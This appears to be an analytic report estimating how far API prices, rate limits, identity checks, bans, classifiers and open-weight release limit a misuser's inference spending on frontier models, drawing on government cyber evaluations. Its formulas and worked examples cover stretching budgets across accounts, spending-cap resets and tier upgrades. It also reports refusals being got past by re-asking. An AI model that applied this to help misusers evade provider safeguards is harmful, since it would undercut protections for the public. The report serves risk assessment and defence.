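# How API Limits and Open-Weight Release Bound a Misuser's Inference Spending

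## What an inference budget is and what limits it for a misuser

Large language models such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Training a model sets its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Training is mostly a one-off expense for the developer, while inference costs money every time anyone uses the model. Providers usually count and price inference by the token.

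Inference budgets were mainly an accounting matter until models began to do better on hard problems by working on them for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, discusses two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 for its model o1. They show that accuracy on a mathematics contest rose with both the computing power used in training and the computing power used to answer each question.

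Two people with the same model can get quite different results from it, depending on how long they can run it. A misuser, meaning a person or group trying to use a model to cause serious harm, can run the model for longer or try more often, so anyone assessing the risk has to assume some limit on this. That assumed limit is the inference budget, the total inference that the misuser can spend on a task, in tokens or dollars, over all attempts. It depends on the misuser's means and on how the developer has released the model.

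### How a task uses up tokens

A single chat reply takes a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Agents use far more. An agent is a model working in a loop, where it issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, and it can continue for hours if nobody stops it. It rereads its working history at each step, so most of the tokens in a long run are text it has already processed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, counts input, output and reasoning tokens toward the budget in its technical paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). AISI's software replaces the older part of an agent's history with a summary once the history passes 130,000 tokens. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens at each step gets through 50 million in 500 steps, which is a long working session,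 but it writes far fewer than 50 million words.

The same budget can go into one long attempt or several short ones. A long attempt lets the agent explore and repair its mistakes, while separate attempts give it more chances to start with a good approach. Evaluators usually state their budget per attempt, which is easy to misread as the total for a task. If a laboratory allows 50 million tokens per attempt and makes five attempts at each task, it may use 250 million tokens on one task, and the larger number corresponds to a misuser's budget.

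### The capability curve

Most evaluations have run a model at one fixed limit and published one score. The alternative is a capability curve, which plots the model's success rate on a set of tasks against the inference budget. McFadyen and colleagues compute theirs in a simple way. Each attempt *i* ends with a score *s*ᵢ, which on most of their tests is 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one. They record the token count κᵢ at which the attempt first reached that score. The attempt then contributes a step:

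Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve S(t) is the average of these steps over all attempts. For example, S(10 million) is the share of attempts that succeeded within their first 10 million tokens. A test with a high token limit therefore also gives the results for every lower limit, but not for higher ones. If the curve is still climbing where the test stopped, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

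METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, accepts a score at a fixed level of spending as sufficient for most purposes if the curve of score against spending flattens at a fairly low budget. A single score is less useful when scores keep rising at high spending. The researcher Noam Brown has proposed, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that evaluators publish the curves.

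### What larger budgets bought in cyber tests

The best evidence that the budget matters comes from AISI's tests of hacking skill. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described a joint study with the security company Irregular, in which AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, well above common practice. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

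AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which is 4.6 doublings at a little over five points each. On such a curve, halving the tokens available for an attempt lowers its chance of success by only about five points, so a limit on access has to shrink the budget many times over to reduce a misuser's chance of success by much.

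The effect is clearer on longer tasks. AISI built a test range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps from first entry to final goal. It estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026) reports that no model AISI tested finished the range with a budget under 30 million tokens. In an earlier AISI comparison of seven models, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its ranges by up to 59%, without reaching a plateau. The operator needed no particular technical skill to obtain this gain, so to that extent money can substitute for expertise. A better model also helps. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

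A success rate per attempt also gives a rough total budget. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (CAISI, 2026). The strongest closed models finished it in six and seven of ten. If those rates held, a misuser would need ten attempts on average with Kimi K3, or up to a billion tokens, and between one and two with the strongest closed models. Ten trials are too few to estimate these rates precisely.

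The range has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route planted by its designers, so success on it may be weak evidence about real attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) partly eases this concern. It describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route, which both models solved in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

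AISI has also expressed the effect of the budget as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI puts the horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and at 14 hours with 50 million.

The direction of that change is well supported, but the second figure is uncertain. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the longest task in the suite was 12 hours and that only six tasks were eight hours or longer, with few timed human runs among them. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation from a fitted curve. The May post also reported that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate any horizon. AISI chose the low cap so that it could compare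 models over time, and it acknowledged that the cap understates what they can do.

AISI compared how long tasks take a human with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them, and found that the two rise together across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Its rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. These figures are best read as orders of magnitude, because they climb faster than the relationship AISI reports, whose exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 implies that a task sixty times as long needs at most about sixty times as many tokens. A tight budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and for a misuser these are likely to be the ambitious ones.

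### Where more inference buys little

Cyber tasks suit long runs unusually well because an exploit either works or fails, and the agent finds out at once. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five other benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and compared their scores at a commonly used budget with their scores at a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Common budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
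|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators already run them on large budgets. HealthBench is usually run on a tiny budget, but multiplying that budget by more than 600 barely changed scores. All six models had levelled off within the first 16,000 tokens.

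Extra inference can still help with medical questions. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of HealthBench tasks that passed rose from 0.50 to 0.78. But someone has to pick out the best answer. In hacking, the attacker can tell that an attempt worked because it gets them into the target system. In medicine or biology, judging the answers may take an expert, and a misuser without expertise could be left with ten plausible answers and no way to choose. A small pilot in the same study suggests that another language model can do much of the choosing on some benchmarks, so this obstacle may not last.

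If a model's performance plateaus early and it gives its best answer within 16,000 tokens, no realistic cap on use will keep that answer from anyone. Protection then has to come from the model's refusals and from filters on its output.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* says that returns to inference diminish and that performance stops improving past a certain number of tokens. Newer measurements support the claim of diminishing returns better than the claim that improvement stops. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving over the whole range, but at a decreasing rate. Past a certain point, fresh attempts helped more than prolonging the old one, so a misuser with money left would do better to start again. *Beyond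 Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of offensive hacking tasks, rose with the dollars spent on each task, while extra spending on a defensive benchmark produced no meaningful improvement. One benchmark on each side is too little evidence to conclude that inference favours attackers in general.

### Four ways of releasing a model

How much inference a misuser can obtain depends heavily on which of four release modes the developer uses to make the model available.

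The most restrictive way to release a model is to offer it only to selected partners. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. An outsider's inference budget for such a model is zero, unless the outsider steals access or a partner misuses it.

Release to verified users is wider. Customers apply, and the developer checks who they are and what they want the model for. OpenAI released the most advanced cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra this way, first to a group of testers and then through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

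Under general release, any customer can use the model through an app or an API, which lets programs send requests to it. A developer can use one set of weights for general and restricted release at the same time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is more permissive, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it.

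In all three modes access is hosted, meaning the model stays on the provider's servers and every request goes through the provider. The provider can charge for use, cap it, ask for identification, watch for abuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model.

Open-weight release removes these controls. The developer publishes the parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss as permanent, since copies can circulate and run on private systems where nobody monitors them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training easily. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times, without needing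 to undo the training.

A strict release mode limits the misuse of one model, but not of a capability that a rival offers in similar form on easier terms. The programmer Simon Willison pointed to such a case in April 2026. AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Claude Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.5 was already on general release (Willison, 2026).

### Three misusers

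The same release mode constrains different people to different degrees. Three types of misuser cover most of the range.

The novice is the best-defined type of misuser. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available, and counts something as a misuse attempt only if this person spends more than two weeks on it. AISI's 50-million-token cyber runs cost about $10 each on average, so $30,000 would pay for about 3,000 of them. A novice is more likely to run short of patience, accounts, or the ability to tell whether the model's answer is right than money.

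An organised criminal group has more resources than a lone misuser. It can divide the labour, buy false identities and use the proceeds of earlier crimes to fund the next one. No settled figure exists for what such a group would spend on inference. One million dollars is a convenient working number, but an assessment that uses it should state that it is an assumption.

A state could spend more than $10 million on a single task if it wanted the result badly enough. This is also an assumption, and it is harder to check than most because the relevant information is secret. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs at probing a model's limits but may not match a state with large resources and specialist staff. It also reports that experts believe determined states could steal the weights of leading models.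 A state that did so could run them on its own machines, where the provider's caps and bans would not apply.

Misusers differ in skill as well as money, and Anthropic sorts them by skill when it assesses chemical and biological risk. Its CB-1 threshold concerns whether a model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Its CB-2 threshold concerns whether a model can replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. A misuser's budget doesn't determine their skill, so an assessment needs to describe both. As McFadyen and colleagues point out, it also needs to cover a model's performance at both small and large inference budgets, because some misusers have far more resources than others.

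Dollar figures also go out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, says the cost of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, but warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. At that rate, what costs a criminal group $1 million this year would cost $100,000 to $200,000 next year and $10,000 to $40,000 the year after. At $10,000, it would be within a novice's means.

### Two formulas for the budget

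With hosted access, a misuser's inference budget is the amount of inference they can afford or the amount the provider allows, whichever is smaller.

**Hosted budget = min(W/p, N × r × L)**

Here W is the money available and p is the blended price, which is the average cost per token of fresh input, cached input and output, weighted by how much of each the task uses. Cached input is text that the provider has kept from an earlier request and charges less for. The money can buy W/p tokens. N is the number of accounts, r is the number of tokens each account can use per day, and L is the account lifetime, which is the number of days before the provider bans the account or the misuser abandons it. Together the accounts can deliver N × r × L tokens. If the misuser has fewer than L days, the number of days available replaces L.

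For open weights, or for stolen ones, no provider stands in the way, and hardware takes the place of accounts.

**Self-run budget = min(W/q, G × h × H)**

In this formula, q is the misuser's cost per token of running the model, whether in rent or in equipment and electricity. G is the number of GPUs, the processors that run such models, h is the number of tokens each GPU handles per day, and H is the number of days available. The formula has no term for a ban, so only the misuser's own deadline or arrest limits H.

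Neither formula accounts for wasted tokens. A misuser uses some tokens on requests that the model refuses, on answers that a filter blocks, and on disguising the purpose of the work. The result of either formula therefore has to be multiplied by the useful share, u, which is the fraction of tokens that advance the task. Safeguards lower u, while vetted access to a more permissive version of a model raises it, so a dishonest customer who passes the vetting is a serious problem even at modest volumes.

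Suppose a novice has $30,000 to spend on a hosted model at a blended price of $10 per million tokens, enough for 3 billion tokens. The novice has one account, which allows 100 million tokens a day, and the provider bans it after 10 days. By then the novice has used 1 billion tokens and still has $20,000. The ban sets the budget because it is the binding limit, the one the misuser reaches first.

The novice in this case could spend all $30,000 through one account that lasted 30 days or three that lasted 10 days each. A fourth account would add nothing because no money would be left. Lower prices would not help a novice with only one 10-day account. AISI's runs of 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with two Claude Opus models, or less than $1 per million. At that price $30,000 would buy about 35 billion tokens, but the account would still deliver only 1 billion. A state with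 $10 million could buy a trillion tokens at the original price of $10 per million, but it would need a thousand 10-day accounts to spend all the money.

What is the ban worth? Suppose that half the tokens are useful, and that an attempt at the task takes 100 million useful tokens and succeeds one time in ten. Without the ban, the novice could afford 15 attempts, with a 79% chance that at least one succeeds. With the ban there are 5 attempts and a 41% chance. That is a real reduction, though hardly a safe result. If a stronger model succeeded seven times in ten, 5 attempts would give a chance above 99%, and the ban would have achieved next to nothing. (These figures treat the attempts as independent. Against a real target, a failed attempt may put the defenders on their guard.)

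The main danger in using these formulas is treating their quantities as unrelated. Accounts cost money, so a larger N leaves a smaller W. Heavy or blatant use may bring a ban sooner, so raising r may shorten L, and a misuser who tries to look innocent may keep an account longer but use it more slowly. The values of r, L and u should therefore all assume the same pattern of behaviour. In the invented case, the reckless novice gets 1 billion tokens, of which 500 million are useful. A patient novice who used 20 million a day for 40 days would get only 800 million, but if 80% of those were useful, the useful total would be higher, at 640 million.

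## What rate limits and prices allow one account to spend

Hosted providers publish most of the figures needed to estimate the blended price (p) and the number of tokens one account can use per day (r). They list a price for each kind of token, a per-minute traffic limit and, for nearly every account, a monthly spending cap.

### Usage tiers

Each provider sorts its API customers into usage tiers with different limits. The limits apply to a whole organisation or project, so creating more keys does not raise them. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Rate limits*, OpenAI's *Rate limits* and Google's guide to its Gemini API. Google's figures date from July 2026, before Gemini 4.

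| Provider and tier | How an account qualifies | Monthly cap | Short-term limit for the top models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and standing | $500 | 500,000 uncached input and 100,000 output tokens a minute |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and standing | $1,000 | 1.5 million and 300,000 a minute |
| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and standing | $200,000 | 4 million and 800,000 a minute |
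| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought | $500 | 1 million tokens a minute |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit bought | $5,000 | 4 million tokens a minute |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 | 40 million tokens a minute |
| Google Tier 1 | Billing account linked | $250 | $10 per ten minutes |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days after first payment | $2,000 | $50 or $200 per ten minutes (versions of the guide differ) |
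| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days after first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | $200 per ten minutes |

The providers also limit requests per minute, but those limits are in the thousands, so an agent sending long requests reaches the token limits first. Google also has token limits, which customers look up in their own accounts. It applies the ten-minute spending limits only to some accounts, depending on their billing history. Anthropic sets one limit for its "Fable 5.x" models, but its footnote lists only Fable 5 and 5.1, so applying that limit to Fable 5.2 is an assumption.

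OpenAI raises a customer's monthly spending cap based on purchases alone. Buying $500 of credit raises the cap from $500 to $200,000. Google also upgrades accounts automatically, but customers can't shorten its waiting periods of 3 and 30 days by paying more. A new Google customer with $30,000 could therefore spend only $2,000 in the first full calendar month. Anthropic publishes no thresholds, so it is unclear how quickly a misuser could reach the Scale tier. Some new customers start below the Start tier, in an Evaluation tier whose lower limits Anthropic describes as part of its protection against fraud and abuse.

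Large customers can negotiate higher limits. Anthropic's Custom tier has no monthly cap, and OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers enterprises capacity beyond their rate limits.

### List prices and discounts

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud give these prices per million tokens for leading models in late 2026:

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
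|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $5.40 | $0.27 | $27.00 |

Some models cost much less. Gemini 4 Argon's prices, for instance, were due to rise on 1 December from $2 to $4 for input and from $10 to $20 for output, according to Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026). The output price also covers the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

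Storing text in the cache costs extra. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a charge of 1.25 times the input price for five minutes of storage, or $10 per million tokens on Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges the same $10 on GPT-6.2 Astra for 30 minutes of storage. Google will begin charging for cache writes in January 2027.

All three providers halve their prices for batch work, where the customer submits many requests together and waits for the results. This suits a misuser with a long list of separate questions, but not an agent, because each of its commands depends on the result of the one before. OpenAI also takes 30% off requests that can wait up to two hours, but an agent that waited two hours at each of 500 steps would need six weeks to finish.

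### Why a long agent run costs so little

At $40 per million, 50 million output tokens would cost $2,000. A real agent run that uses 50 million tokens costs far less because very few of them are output tokens.

Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the model rereads the history at every step, so the total text it processes grows with the square of the session's length. If each step adds 3,000 tokens, the history is 120,000 tokens long after 40 steps, but the model has read about 2.5 million tokens in total. Caching makes the rereading cheap, and summarising the older history, as AISI's software does, keeps the history from growing without limit.

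As a formula, the blended price is:

**p = (cached share × cached price) + (fresh share × fresh price) + (output share × output price)**

As an example, take an agent that runs for 500 steps and uses 100,000 tokens at each. Of these, 96,000 are cached history, 3,000 are new input and 1,000 are output. The shares are invented, but they are plausible for an agent that issues short commands and reads longer results. On Claude Fable 5.2, the whole run costs:

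- $9.60 for 48 million cached tokens
- $15.00 for 1.5 million tokens of new input, at the $10 rate for writing to the cache
- $20.00 for 500,000 output tokens

The Fable run costs $44.60 for 50 million tokens, or about $0.89 per million. The same run costs about $54 on GPT-6.2 Astra ($1.08 per million) and $35 on Gemini 4 Neon ($0.69 per million). Without caching, the Fable run would cost about $416.

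The estimate is sensitive to how much the agent writes. If it wrote 2,000 tokens at each step, and so had an extra 1,000 to read back, the Fable run would cost about $69. Pauses can also raise the cost, because if the cache lapses, storing a 100,000-token history again costs $1 instead of the two cents it would have cost to read it from the cache.

Headline prices can also understate how fast agent work is getting cheaper. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut its input and output prices by 20% but its cached input price by 60%. The cost of the example run fell 41%, from about $92 to $54. An assessor who updated p from the headline prices would account for only about half of that drop.

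Measured costs are in the same range. In the joint study with Irregular, the most expensive of AISI's 50-million-token runs cost less than $60, and the average was about $10. The average probably includes many runs that ended early because the task was solved, so a run that uses all 50 million tokens likely costs closer to the maximum. AISI's runs on "The Last Ones" cost $0.85 per million tokens, close to the estimate for Fable 5.2.

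$30,000 buys 500 runs at $60 each, or 3,000 at the average cost. The lower number is the safer estimate of how many full-length attempts a novice could afford, and the higher one applies only if most attempts end early.

Irregular limited its agents by number of turns, and its runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. The company proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $90, a success costs $900 on average when one attempt in ten succeeds, and about $130 when seven in ten do. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first fell as the budget per attempt grew, then rose as agents spent tokens on attempts that had already gone wrong. A misuser who knew roughly which budget gave the lowest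 cost per success could get more successes for the same money by abandoning attempts at that point and starting again.

### What one account can use in a day and a month

The same agent run counts differently toward each provider's rate limit. Anthropic doesn't count cached reads, so the output limit is the one that binds. If output is 1% of all tokens, a Start account limited to 100,000 output tokens a minute can process 10 million tokens a minute in total. OpenAI estimates a request's tokens from its length in characters, which suggests that cached text counts in full. If so, a Build account can process only 1 million tokens a minute, including cached text.

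The next table applies the blended prices above to the lowest and highest standard tiers. It assumes that Google's July limits apply to Gemini 4 Neon at Google Cloud's price, and it uses $100,000 as the cap for Tier 3.

| Account and model | Most in one day | Most in one month | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start, Fable 5.2 | 560 million tokens ($500) | The same | 56 minutes |
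| OpenAI Build, GPT-6.2 Astra | 460 million ($500) | The same | 7.7 hours |
| Google Tier 1, Gemini 4 Neon | 360 million ($250) | The same | 4.2 hours |
| Anthropic Scale, Fable 5.2 | 115 billion ($103,000) | 224 billion ($200,000) | 1.9 days |
| OpenAI Grow, GPT-6.2 Astra | 58 billion ($62,000) | 185 billion ($200,000) | 3.2 days |
| Google Tier 3, Gemini 4 Neon | 42 billion ($29,000) | 145 billion ($100,000) | 3.5 days |

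These figures are ceilings, and reaching them would take many agents in parallel, because a single agent that takes half a minute per step uses only 200,000 tokens a minute. OpenAI also advises customers to raise heavy traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, an account would need about two and a half hours to go from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute.

A new account reaches its monthly spending cap long before the rate limit would restrict its spending. A novice with $30,000 would need five years to spend it through one Start account. In the top tiers, the novice would run out of money before reaching the cap, after about seven hours at full speed on Anthropic's Scale tier. A criminal group with $1 million would reach the cap of $200,000 a month and need five months to spend its money through one account. A state with $10 million would need more than four years,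 unless it negotiated a higher limit or used more accounts.

Averaged over 30 days, r is about 12 to 19 million tokens a day for a new account and 5 to 7.5 billion for one in the top tier. The average is misleading for a short-lived account, because its owner can spend the whole monthly cap at once. If Anthropic banned a Start account on its tenth day, the misuser could already have used the full 560 million tokens. The caps also reset with the calendar month, so a misuser who opened an account on the 31st could spend $500 that day and another $500 the next. For short-lived accounts, it is better to replace r × L with the cap divided by p, multiplied by the number of calendar months in which the account is open, whenever that gives a smaller number.

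### Subscriptions and free access

Subscription limits are harder to convert into tokens because providers tend to express them as messages or shares of a weekly allowance. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) says that ChatGPT's $100 and $200 monthly plans include GPT-6 Astra up to a message cap. For Claude, claudefa.st (2026) reports that Max subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5.1, while subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan had to buy usage credits for it. Anthropic now offers Fable 5.2 on both plans.

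Parallel agents can use up a weekly allowance quickly. In September 2026 a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported on the OpenAI community forum that a security scan with many workers had consumed a week's allowance in about 44 minutes. This suggests that weekly limits interrupt large agent jobs, though one user's complaint isn't enough to establish how many tokens the plan provides.

Free access offers less than paid access. Anthropic gives new API users a small amount of credit. Google offers free tokens on some models but keeps its most advanced models for paying customers. OpenAI allows free API accounts up to $100 of use a month, but its published rate limits for Astra start with the first paid tier.

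### Which limit matters for which task

These prices and rate limits barely constrain a misuser who has dozens of questions to ask over several weeks. Sixty answers of 16,000 tokens each, the length by which all six models' scores had levelled off on HealthBench, come to about a million tokens. Even if all of these were output tokens, they would cost less than $40 on Fable 5.2. Any paid account can generate that many in a day, and a subscription may well be enough.

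One 50-million-token agent run also fits within a new account's limits. A Start account could pay for 11 such runs a month on Fable 5.2, at an estimated $45 each. OpenAI's lowest paid tier would allow the run to finish in 50 minutes, but most single agents would take longer than that. At half a minute per step, 500 steps take a little over four hours. The limits start to constrain a misuser only when they want dozens of runs.

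A billion-token search, such as 20 of these runs, would cost roughly $700 to $1,100. A novice with $30,000 could afford that, but the spending cap would stretch the search over two calendar months on Anthropic's Start tier and three on the lowest paid tiers at OpenAI and Google, if the account never moved up. Moving up a tier could make the delay much shorter. Anthropic's Build tier would cover the Fable search in one month. At OpenAI, the misuser could buy $500 of credit and move straight to the top tier, where twenty agents working in parallel would finish in an afternoon.

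The cost of a search depends on its kind as well as its size. Instead of running agents, a misuser might ask for 100,000 separate answers, each using 1,000 input tokens and 9,000 output tokens. That is also a billion tokens, but it would cost $36,800 on Fable 5.2, about 40 times as much as the agent runs. The novice couldn't afford that at the standard price, though the batch discount would reduce it to $18,400. Converting an inference budget from tokens into dollars therefore requires knowing the mix of input and output.

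### Why providers can raise the limits

Rate limits exist mainly to share out computing capacity, and spending caps to control bills. Anthropic and OpenAI also mention misuse, but OpenAI's example is someone flooding the API with requests to overload it, which threatens the service and has little to do with dangerous help from a model. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* describes its tiers as a way to manage load and give customers fair access. In the same March 2026 announcement, Google lowered the spending needed to reach the higher tiers and introduced spending caps that developers can set for their own projects. PPC Land (2026) reported that a billing error seven months earlier had left some developers with bills above $70,000.

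Providers' published criteria for raising a customer's limits mostly concern payment and account history, so a provider can raise the limits without reviewing what the customer is doing with the model. Anthropic also considers an account's standing, and Google says it may refuse an upgrade in rare cases, but neither describes assessing dangerous capabilities as part of the decision.

The limits also rise for everyone as providers add capacity. Willison (2025) recorded that Anthropic's top tier allowed 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute in September 2025. A Start account, the entry level, now has the same limits for Claude Opus 5.5, and a Scale account has five times as much. A risk assessment that took the 2025 top tier as its upper bound would now underestimate how many tokens one account can use.

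## How identity checks and bans shorten a misuser's access

A spending cap on one account does little against a misuser who can open ten accounts and keep them all. Providers can limit such a person in three ways, each of which lowers a different term in the hosted-budget formula. Identity checks lower N, the number of accounts a person can hold. Bans lower L, the number of days an account lasts. Classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers, lower u, the share of tokens that advances the task.

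### What providers check, and when

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes an identity check for every new customer. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks ordinary users for a government ID. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, API customers may have to pass a check before using certain models or features. A person shows an original ID and, if asked, takes a selfie, while a business supplies its legal name, address and official documents. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who attempt more.

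When OpenAI introduced the rule in April 2025, one ID could verify a new organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). A misuser could therefore have verified about four organisations a year with one genuine passport. Now a misuser who wants ten verified accounts needs nine other people's identities. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had, so the rule lowers N only for the models and features that require verification.

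Anthropic also checks users' identities selectively. Its *Identity verification on Claude* describes prompts when a user tries to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, and for other safety or legal reasons. The user needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The process usually takes less than five minutes.

An Anthropic privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 connects these checks to appeals. The company's spokesperson said the change covers a small group of users whose accounts have been flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The spokesperson did not say how large the group is, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *Anthropic更新隐私政策，部分Claude用户需上传证件完成身份核验* (2026). A check at this stage affects L more than N, because the account is already open and the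 check helps determine whether it stays open.

Legitimate users can also lose their accounts after such checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who said their accounts were suspended after they verified their identity. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause.

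### Vetted access to more permissive models

OpenAI checks much more before it relaxes a model's safeguards for cyber work. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added tiers for people who could show that they were cyber defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide describes what each level of approval unlocks:

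| Level of access | Main requirements | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, for an individual | Paid plan, identity check, stronger account security, physical security key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approval for the higher tier | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber for organisations |
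| GPT-6 Cyber | Red approval, separate approval for the model, and a network address on OpenAI's list | Access to a specialised cyber model |

The identity check for individuals covers a government ID, bank-style know-your-customer checks, and signals such as device health, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The security key makes it harder for an outsider to take over a verified account. Organisations fill in a form about who they are and how they will use the models, and OpenAI makes their answers part of the contract.

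Daybreak keeps most people away from the permissive settings, but it raises u for anyone who gets through. If approval raised a dishonest customer's useful share from 20% to 90%, that one account would be worth four and a half ordinary ones. OpenAI's usage policies still apply after approval, and its systems can block or slow a request that looks high-risk, or send it to a fallback model.

Vetting can also fail because of technical faults. OpenAI found one in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected and told their owners to apply again. The guide does not give the number of accounts or how long the fault lasted. Assessments should allow for the possibility that such errors let unvetted people reach a permissive model.

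Release only to selected partners, as with Claude Mythos Preview, goes further and sets N to zero for outsiders. The risk from insiders remains, and it depends more on the number of users than on the number of partners. Fifty partners with 200 users each would give 10,000 people access to the model.

### How classifiers lower the useful share

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. Its classifiers should block every prohibited use, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits, even though security professionals do it every day. Anthropic expects to keep blocking this work until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate. Low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning public systems, often gets through, though the classifiers still block a large fraction of it. Benign work, such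 as fixing known bugs, should pass.

Anthropic calls the harmless work it blocks as a precaution its "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It gives no block rate for any of the four groups, so we can't calculate u from its description. The description does suggest that u varies widely by task. A misuser who asks for malware will probably get almost nothing, while one whose work resembles ordinary defence may get most of it done.

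Even a low block rate can stop a long agent run. Suppose a classifier blocks 1% of an agent's steps at random. If the agent can carry on after a block, the misuser loses about 1% of the tokens. If every block ends the run, an agent that needs 500 steps has less than a 1% chance of finishing. At the same rate, someone asking 60 separate questions would be blocked less than once on average. An assessor therefore has to know both how often blocks occur and what happens after one. Assessors also need to account for OpenAI's fallback model, because a rerouted request still uses tokens but may get a weaker answer.

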